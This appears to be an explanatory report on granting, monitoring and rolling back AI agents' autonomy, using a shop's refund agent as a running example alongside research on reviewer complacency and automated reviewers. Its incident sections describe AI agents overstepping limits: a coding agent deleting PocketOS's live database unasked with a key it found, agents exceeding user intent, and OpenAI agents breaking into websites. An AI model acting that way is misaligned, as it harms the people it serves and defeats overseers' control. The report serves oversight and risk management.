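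The low figure is hard to interpret. Some makers may not plan any changes that would need a new submission. Others may not know early enough which changes they will want, since a plan has to be specific and the FDA advises keeping the number of changes small. The FDA also issued its final guidance only in December 2024. Still, anyone who cites these plans in response to the complaint about delay should acknowledge that about 95% of recent devices don't have one.

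The FDA is considering another way to save time for generative AI, which is to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also describes a proposal to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious an error would be. These are only questions so far, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes no change of policy. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

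Relying on monitoring with less evidence beforehand would make sense where harm shows quickly and someone can reverse it. If a shop's agent sends out wrong address labels, the shop will hear about it within days and can post the parcels again. Monitoring is a poor substitute for evidence beforehand when the harm is slow, hidden or permanent, as it can be with a blood pressure drug.

Pre-agreed changes work better in a shop than you would expect from the FDA's numbers, because the shop's next steps are easier to predict. The finance director could approve a series of increases now, raising the limit on refunds that need no approval from $20 to $30, then $40, then $50. Each step would need another 1,000 cases at the new size with at most 28 wrong drafts, followed by its own trial on a small share of cases. Cancellations, a new model or any refund above $50 would need a fresh record.

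This replaces four approvals with one but keeps all the testing and the same limit of 28 throughout. The finance director also sees the final step before agreeing to the first. If refunds up to $50 needed no approval, the shop would bear the full $600 a week in wrong refunds. If that is too much, the series should stop below $50.

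## Keeping human review effective as volume grows

If the shop grows from 1,000 refund requests a week to 5,000, reading every draft will take 167 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. The shop can hire more reviewers, or it can choose which cases a person still reads. It also has to keep reviewers alert, because people who spend hours checking a system that is nearly always right start to miss its mistakes.

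### Choosing which cases to check

A person should see the cases where a mistake would do the most harm or where nobody could reverse it. The same goes for cases unlike anything in the agent's record, and for cases where the agent seems unsure. Finally, the person should see a random share of everything else. At 5,000 requests a week, the shop's rules might look like this:

| Reason to check | The shop's rule | Cases a week | When |
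|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Refunds above $40 | 500 | Before action |
| Irreversibility | Replies that tell the customer to throw the item away | 25 | Before action |
| Novelty | Products on sale for less than a month | 200 | Before action |
| Uncertainty | Two runs of the agent on the same complaint disagree | 150 | Before action |
| Random share | Drawn from the cases that no other rule selects | 100 | Next day |

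If no case meets more than one rule, reviewers check 975 cases in about 33 hours, which is how long full review took at the old volume.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar way of sorting a coding agent's actions. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, since developers can see and reverse the edits later. Another AI system reviews the remaining actions, such as most shell commands and requests to outside services.

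The agent's own uncertainty is a useful but unreliable guide to which cases need review. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. So the agent can sometimes tell when a task is beyond it, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. The shop can safely add a case to the review pile when the agent is unsure, but the agent's confidence isn't a good enough reason to remove a case that another rule has picked.

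### Why some cases must be random

The first four rules reflect what the manager already expects to go wrong, so they can't reveal a problem that nobody expected. Suppose the agent gets 1% of the 4,125 unselected cases wrong, or about 41 a week. Then a supplier changes the packaging of a popular lamp, the agent starts to misread customers' photos, and the error rate rises to 4%. About 165 wrong refunds go out each week, but the 875 cases that the first four rules select look the same as before. In the random 100, the expected number of errors rises from one to four a week. Over four weeks, the manager would see about 16 errors instead of four, and would probably notice the difference.

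The random share also lets the shop estimate the agent's overall error rate. The selected cases can't do this because the shop chose them for being expensive or strange.

How much a sample detects depends on its size and on how rare the errors are. If the error rate is *p*, a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a system that handles 1,000 cases a month:

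| Error rate | Sample | Chance that it contains an error | Chance that a reviewer who catches 70% finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% (50 cases) | 39% | 30% |
| 1% | 10% (100 cases) | 63% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% (50 cases) | 5% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10% (100 cases) | 10% | 7% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a 10% sample would have only a 70% chance of including at least one error in a year. Utah plans samples of this size for Doctronic's third phase. They are mostly useful for tracking common errors, so rare and severe errors need checks beforehand and limits such as the daily budget.

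How well a random sample detects errors depends far more on the number of cases checked than on the percentage. A 10% sample of 1,000 cases and a 1% sample of 10,000 both contain 100 cases, so they detect errors about equally well. A business can therefore handle ten times as many cases without adding random checks. But a manager who checks a fixed percentage will check too few cases in a small new task, where 10% of 100 cases is only ten.

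### What review costs and what it saves

The average saving from reviewing a case is the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch times the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $5, errors occur in 1% of cases, and reviewers catch 70% of them. Reviewing every case then saves money only if an error costs more than about $714. The average saving per review is $1.40 if an error costs $200 and $14 if it costs $2,000.

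By the same formula, if each error costs $200, selective review saves more than it costs only in groups of cases where the system is wrong more than about 3.6% of the time. If each error costs $2,000, reviewing every case is worth the cost only if reviewers catch at least a quarter of the errors.

By this measure, full review of the refund agent's work cost more than it saved, taking $667 a week in wages to stop $480 of bad refunds. The shop spent the other $187 to learn how often the agent was wrong, which it had to know before it could safely check less. At the agent's 2% error rate and the employee's 80% catch rate, a 67-cent check pays for itself only if a mistake would cost more than about $42. That is roughly why the shop's rule for harm starts at $40.

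All these sums depend on the catch rate, and organisations seldom measure it.

### How well people catch mistakes

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied this problem in pilots and other operators. They call it automation complacency, which means watching a reliable machine less closely than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice didn't overcome it. Training and instructions also failed to prevent automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

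This problem gets worse when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did. The refund agent is wrong in 2% of cases. If reading complaints is like reading X-rays in this respect, reviewers will miss a larger share of the agent's mistakes as it improves and makes fewer of them.

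Recent experiments with AI agents support the same conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct. In the first round, people fixed the hidden defect in only ten of 36 tasks (28%).

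After that round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). The feedback probably helped, but everyone received it, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Participants were also often confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the misses.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a reviewer who has just found a serious error will be alert for the next case and back to normal soon after.

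Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, with 12 people in each, on an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a food order, but the basket held only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they became more confident in the answers whose errors they had missed.

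All of this evidence comes from short sessions with tasks that the researchers set. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for being either artificial in this way or purely conceptual. A nurse or an accountant who will be held responsible for a mistake may well read more carefully than a volunteer.

### How developers approve a coding agent's actions

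In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to use its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were probably less careful than developers working on real projects, because they had nothing of their own to lose. But real users approve 97% of prompts, so the difference may not be large.

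At a 13.6% catch rate, the review in the earlier example would save $2.72 per case instead of $14, so it would no longer be worth the $5 it costs.

People take more interest in larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they read them. The figure doesn't prove that people catch more danger in plans, because many of those rejections must be matters of taste.

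Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

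The rise in interruptions as users gain experience is harder to interpret. The reasons Anthropic lists for interruptions only partly support its view that the rise is a sign of active monitoring. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. People therefore supervise least closely where mistakes are probably hardest to spot, though complex work also has far more steps to approve.

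### Does reviewing wear away the skill to review?

Tiredness passes overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage and that "oversight degrades the overseer." To supervise well, people must know the task, think critically and understand what the agent is doing. They keep these abilities by doing the work, which the agent now does, so they get worse at supervising the longer they do it.

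The paper also describes a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on people's approval, and a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would teach the model to produce more work like that, which makes careless approval even easier.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

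This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older machines, from developers' accounts of their own work, or from people who used AI to write. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues only partly supports its argument. Skill seemed to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%. But people with more experience of AI agents did no better or worse than the rest, which counts against both the idea that users simply adapt and the theory that they lose skill. With 36 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

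The worry is reasonable for a business even without proof. An employee who has approved drafts for two years has read thousands of complaints but decided hardly any, and new employees may never learn to decide one alone.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners by projecting pictures of guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports laboratory experiments in which planted targets also helped people find real ones.

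The shop could do the same by adding ten wrong drafts a week to the 1,000 or so that its employee reads. The payment system must block payment on these drafts even if the employee approves them. The extra reading takes 20 minutes a week. If the employee has stopped 32 of the 40 planted drafts after four weeks, the catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 64% to 91%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who catches only a third of the wrong drafts. The log should mark the planted drafts so that they don't count against the agent.

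*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for any agent whose permission depends on human approval, along with records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. A shop that lists refunds as "supervised" in its register could have this problem without knowing it.

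Planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Employees may also resent the tests, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers can misuse. The shop should tell its employees that it plants errors, and should respond to a bad week with a break or a change of work before considering anything harsher.

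Counting clicks and keystrokes is a poor substitute for such tests, because a reviewer who seems idle may be reading. In the Python experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it, and they typed for a smaller share of the time when they caught it.

### Second reviewers, shorter sessions and practice

When a second employee checks some of the same cases, they should do so without seeing the agent's draft or the first employee's decision, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

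Blind review can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two employees separately check the same 1,000 cases. The first finds 16 errors and the second finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second employee found 12 of the 16 errors that the first found, or 75%, so the second employee's 15 errors are probably about 75% of the total, which would be about 20. Together they found 19, so about one is left. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Some errors are surely hard for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low.

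Limiting session length is cheaper. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people couldn't keep up efficient attention for hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show that if reviewers tire as their load grows, sending them every action can let more danger through than sending them a selection. The shop might stop each employee after 50 drafts, or about 100 minutes, and switch them to other work. The 50 comes from Anthropic's permission prompts and is only a starting guess for refunds, so the shop should check whether employees miss more planted errors late in a session.

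Asking people for fewer decisions also helps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Other tools run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps it from damaging anything outside. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A badly configured sandbox removes the prompts without providing the protection, so someone has to test it.

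Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI to avoid losing the skill. An employee who settles 20 complaints a week from scratch, at six minutes each, spends two hours on them. If the agent runs silently on the same complaints, the shop also gets 20 blind comparisons and a current measure of how well people do the job. Practice probably does preserve skill, but there is little direct evidence that it makes people better at supervising agents, and the older research suggests it won't cure complacency.

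### Automated reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and fatigue didn't affect it. A quick filter, set to err on the side of flagging, checks each action, and a slower model rechecks whatever the filter flags. Neither stage sees the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

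Real misbehaviour is harder to catch than a planted command. Anthropic reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had actually gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. For the shop, that would mean about 20 needless interruptions in 5,000 requests.

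Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users mostly chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The main weakness of automated review is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An agent and a reviewer built on the best available models may therefore be especially likely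 to make the same mistakes.

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, *n* judges are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some items were ambiguous enough to divide people too, so the models may share fewer errors on clearer work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of automated judge made many of the same mistakes as language models.

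Suppose the refund agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 requests, and an automated reviewer catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none, the shop should expect about four wrong refunds to go out. But if eight of the errors come from a kind of photo that both models misread, the reviewer misses all eight and about two of the other 12. About ten wrong refunds go out, more than twice as many as the shop expected. An employee who reads only what the reviewer flags will never see those eight, so the random sample has to include cases that passed every automatic check.

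A model from another company may reduce the overlap a little, but a check that uses different information will probably reduce it more. For example, the carrier's tracking record can contradict a claim that a parcel never arrived, even if the customer's email convinces both models.

### When approving every action is worth the cost

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that some security experts want companies to move beyond keeping a human in the loop. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such rules, but its testers' 13.6% figure still deserves attention.

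Still, a weak check can be worth having if it is cheap. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage, and each approval takes a developer five seconds, or about 8 cents at $60 an hour. A developer who catches 13.6% of these harmful commands saves an average of nearly 14 cents per command reviewed, so even careless review saves more than it costs.

Human review adds little once a better check is in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943, a gain worth about half a cent per command. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, compared with 15% of the others. Six cases are too few to be sure of the gap, but it suggests that some commands are hard for both people and the automated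 reviewer to catch.

Having people approve every action makes much more sense when mistakes are expensive and hard to undo, the caseload is small enough for reviewers to stay attentive, and reviewers know something the system doesn't. Utah's renewals came close to meeting these conditions. Doctronic's physicians held up 9% of the renewals that the system recommended, so they evidently weren't approving out of habit.

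Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automated approval for all his own coding. When the agent reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he turns automated approval off and reads each review himself.

Full review is also worthwhile for a new task at first, even if the errors it stops would not justify the effort on their own, because it gives a first measurement of how often the system fails.

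## Rolling back when results worsen

Suppose the refund agent has been issuing small refunds without approval for two months. An employee then notices that it has paid a total of $480 to 40 customers who had only asked where their parcels were. The manager can require approval again in a minute by changing one setting. To recover the money, the company would have to write to all 40 customers, and it would probably never get most of it back.

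An organisation can nearly always roll back an AI's autonomy by changing a setting, but it often can't undo what the AI has already done, for example by recovering money. Utah could require physicians to approve every Doctronic prescription renewal from this afternoon, but a patient who collected the wrong tablets this morning would still have them. Someone could phone the patient and tell them to stop taking the tablets, provided the log shows which patients to call.

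Rollback should come before cleanup, because an agent that keeps running can add to the damage. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it. For the same reason, the agent that caused the problem shouldn't repair it unsupervised.

Rollback can also fail. The vendor may have withdrawn the earlier model, or the employees who used to approve refunds may have left. And changing a setting doesn't necessarily stop payments already in a queue.

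### Triggers

Five kinds of event should make the shop reconsider a permission:

| Trigger | Example | What happens automatically | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Seven wrong refunds in a week's 100 checks | Every refund needs approval again | Whether the agent got worse or the week was unlucky |
| One severe event | A refund to the wrong account | The agent's payments stop | How far to roll back, and what to undo |
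| Unfamiliar inputs | Complaints about a new product jump from 4% to 20% of the total | Those complaints go to employees | Whether to narrow the whole task |
| New model or tool version | The vendor updates the model | Every refund needs approval again | How much new testing the change needs |
| Lapsed evidence | The permission reaches its expiry date | The permission ends | Whether old results still apply before that date |

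In general, automatic rules should be able to reduce a permission, but only a person should be able to restore it. If a false alarm sends 300 refunds back for approval, the shop loses ten hours of staff time a week, which is less harmful than letting a real fault run over a holiday weekend. In Utah's newer pilots, a similar rule returns the whole system to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

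An alarm that only notifies people may not stop the activity that triggered it. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July 2026, but the tests continued both times.

Automatic stops are a bad idea when stopping is dangerous. A refund can wait, but a car on a freeway or a system that manages a patient's drip needs a safe way to stop, which someone has to design and test beforehand.

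### Why demotion needs its own threshold

The shop let the agent skip approval because at most 28 in 1,000 of the agent's drafts, or 2.8%, were wrong. The shop could use the same standard to decide when to bring approval back. It would require approval again after a week in which three or more of 100 checked refunds were wrong, and lift the requirement after a week with two or fewer.

That rule would change the setting too often. An agent whose true error rate stays at 2% will make three or more errors in about 32% of samples of 100. The setting would change about 23 times a year with no change in the agent's performance, and employees would soon stop taking the changes seriously.

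With a limit of seven errors, the same agent would trigger a rollback about once every five years. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't switch constantly at 20. Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice also has separate limits for promotion and demotion.

The gap between the limits delays the alarm. If the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, a week's 100 checks have a 23% chance of containing seven or more errors, so the shop would wait about four weeks on average for the alarm. If the employee who does the checks misses a fifth of the errors, the average wait is more than nine weeks.

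To catch moderate rises in the error rate, the shop could add a second rule that brings back approval after 16 errors in 400 checks over four weeks. If the checks find every error, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time has about an 85% chance of reaching 16, while one that is wrong 2% of the time has less than a 1% chance. The weekly rule still catches sudden failures, since an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would trigger it in 88% of weeks.

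### What delay costs

A larger business might have an agent that takes 500 actions a day. If the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 5%, it makes 20 extra errors a day. That adds up to 300 extra errors if the business notices after 15 days, and 40 if it notices after two.

How quickly the business notices worse results depends largely on how many actions people check each day. Suppose it sets an alert for seven or more errors in 200 checks. At the higher error rate, 200 checks have an 88% chance of triggering the alert. Completing them takes two days at 100 checks a day, but about 15 days at 13 a day.

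The extra 87 checks a day take nearly three hours and cost about $58 at $20 an hour, or roughly $21,000 a year. If an error costs $30, noticing the rise 13 days earlier saves $7,800, so the extra checks pay for themselves only if such a rise happens about three times a year. If an error costs $300, one such rise every three or four years is enough.

Some of the delay comes from reporting and review rather than statistics. A weekly report can take up to seven days to reach the manager, who may spend three more checking the figures and another five waiting for a meeting. An automatic rollback removes the last two delays but causes an occasional false alarm. At the original 1% error rate, applying the rule of seven errors in 200 to a fresh sample every two days would produce slightly less than one false alarm a year.

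### Making permission depend on current evidence

A rollback triggered by an error count comes only after the agent has made mistakes. Shajari's November 2026 proposal would withdraw a permission earlier, when the evidence that justified it stops applying.

The owner first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the conditions under which it was collected. A program keeps checking, separately, whether the evidence is still valid and whether it applies to the present situation. For example, the shop's 1,000 checked drafts remain a true record after it switches to a new model, but they no longer describe the agent it is using. The program works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, such as "fewer than 4% of small refunds are wrong", and the owner's policy determines what those claims allow the agent to do.

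The scheme also blocks queued actions if the agent's permission has changed since they were approved. Each change gives the permission a new version number, and every approved action is labeled with the version in force at the time. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. Before the order leaves the queue, market conditions change, the agent's trading limit shrinks, and the version becomes 42. A checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the old order, which would need new approval.

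Shajari's simulated tests covered withdrawing permission, restoring it, ignoring an irrelevant change and rejecting an outdated order. Whether the scheme would work in a real business depends on several assumptions:

- **Someone notices the change.** A vendor might update a model without telling the shop.
- **Someone listed the condition.** If the manager never wrote down that the evidence came from customers' photos of the old packaging, new packaging won't affect the permission.
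- **Every action passes through the checkpoint.** An agent that finds another route can ignore the version number.
- **The withdrawal arrives in time.** Shajari accepts that once an outside provider has irrevocably accepted an action, a later change can't prevent it.

The second assumption seems the hardest to meet, because people tend to discover which conditions mattered only after something has gone wrong. The scheme also needs separate limits for withdrawing and restoring permission. Otherwise, the agent will repeatedly lose and regain permission when the market hovers around the limit. A small shop could still use the simplest part of the scheme by having its payment system reject anything approved under an old version of the permission.

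### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its live database on 24 April 2026 because an agent found a route nobody had blocked.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in PocketOS's test environment, it found that a credential didn't match. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a key to Railway's systems, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*,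 reports that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments.

The limit on the agent's access failed. PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but the key still allowed the deletion. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. He blamed Railway for not offering narrower keys. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that the company did offer them but admitted that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. A key limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live database.

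Cancelling the key would have been an easy rollback, but it wouldn't have restored the deleted data. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions sent by software took effect at once. The regular backups were also in the deleted volume, and the latest other copy PocketOS could use was three months old.

PocketOS restored that copy. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental businesses had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

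Railway could recover the data because it also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, and it now also delays deleting backups.

The lasting loss was much smaller than Crane's widely shared post suggests, since he wrote it before the recovery. But PocketOS was lucky to have a backup it didn't know about. For three days, neither company could say whether the data could be recovered, and the rental businesses had to work as if it couldn't.

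### Cruise loses its driverless permits

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its permits because of what one of its cars did after a crash and how the company reported it. The fullest account is an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise and General Motors hired the firm, which didn't interview the regulators.

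On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

The car's fallback was to pull over, which is often right after a minor collision. Here it probably added to her injuries. An automatic safety response depends on the system correctly identifying what has happened, but a system often needs its fallback because it has got something wrong.

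More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators the next day. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. In the meetings, employees played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reported that they preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Connection problems probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. In a fourth, the video played properly, and San Francisco officials noticed the car's second movement and asked about it.

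California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the DMV in effect returned the company to an earlier stage.

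Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, asked the DMV's director whether it made sense to suspend the permit over a crash that a human driver had started. The question was reasonable, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. But the human driver didn't cause the dragging, and every car with the same software could have done the same thing. Regulators also depend heavily on a company's own reports to judge its safety, so once they believe it has left out the most important fact about a crash, they have good reason to doubt its other reports.

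Cruise soon paused driverless operations in all its cities and recalled 950 vehicles to fix their software. In December 2023, it announced it was cutting 24% of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

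### Having a fallback ready

A shop that turns its agent off still has 1,000 refund requests a week to settle. An employee takes about six minutes to settle one from scratch, so all of them take about 100 hours. If employees have 40 hours a week to spare, they can settle about 400 requests, and the other 600 pile up every week.

A partial fallback may be enough. If the agent still drafts and employees approve everything, the work takes 33 hours. If even drafting is unsafe, ordinary code could pay the 600 claims for parcels the carrier has marked as lost. Employees would handle the other 400, which would take all 40 available hours. Someone would have to write the code in advance. Employees also need working accounts, current instructions and enough recent practice, because people lose skills they leave to an agent.

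The fallback for data is a backup that someone has tested by restoring it. Every few months, the shop should load its latest copy into an empty system, time the restoration, and count the missing orders. If it makes copies nightly and restoring one takes six hours, it could lose up to a day of orders and most of a working day. It should keep at least one copy where the agent's key can't reach it and the command that deletes the original can't delete it too.

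### Telling the people affected

A quick rollback does little for people who don't know they need to protect themselves. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieced together the delays from emails and texts released to parliament:

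| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, researching medical spending, breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
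| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI had documented the breach. The company found it during a review of billions of agent runs, so faster disclosure would have required better monitoring as well as prompter reporting. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. It wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours.

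OpenAI reported finding no evidence that the agent reached personal information or patients' records. That makes the delay less harmful, but until the agency knew about the breach, it could not check this for itself or repair the weakness. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported that officials were furious.

Late notice also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator. In 117 of them, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it.

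A shop can avoid some of this by deciding beforehand who will tell customers, how soon, and through which channel. For business partners, it should have a named contact and a phone number. The first message should include the worst known fact, even if the investigation is unfinished. In Cruise's case, that would have taken one sentence about the dragging.

### Why organisations resist rollback

Rollback is easiest soon after an AI is given more autonomy, when the old arrangements are still in place. A year later, the employees who reviewed refunds have new jobs, and the budget no longer covers their old positions.

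Suppose the shop now handles 5,000 requests a week with 33 hours of selective review. Returning to full review would take another 134 hours a week, which means hiring more than three employees for a total of about $2,680 a week. The manager knows this cost exactly but can only estimate how much harm the agent will do if it keeps going, which makes it tempting to keep waiting for another week of figures. Rolling back may also mean admitting that a project the manager championed has gone badly.

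Cruise faced similar pressure. While the DMV was considering its response to the crash, the company was asking it to approve a larger fleet in San Francisco. Vogt described his call on the morning of the suspension as a "Hail Mary", and his colleagues asked for at least a day's delay.

The expiry date in the shop's register helps here because someone has to produce recent evidence to renew a permission that everyone has got used to. But if no one at the shop can take over the work on that date, the manager will renew the permission regardless of the evidence.

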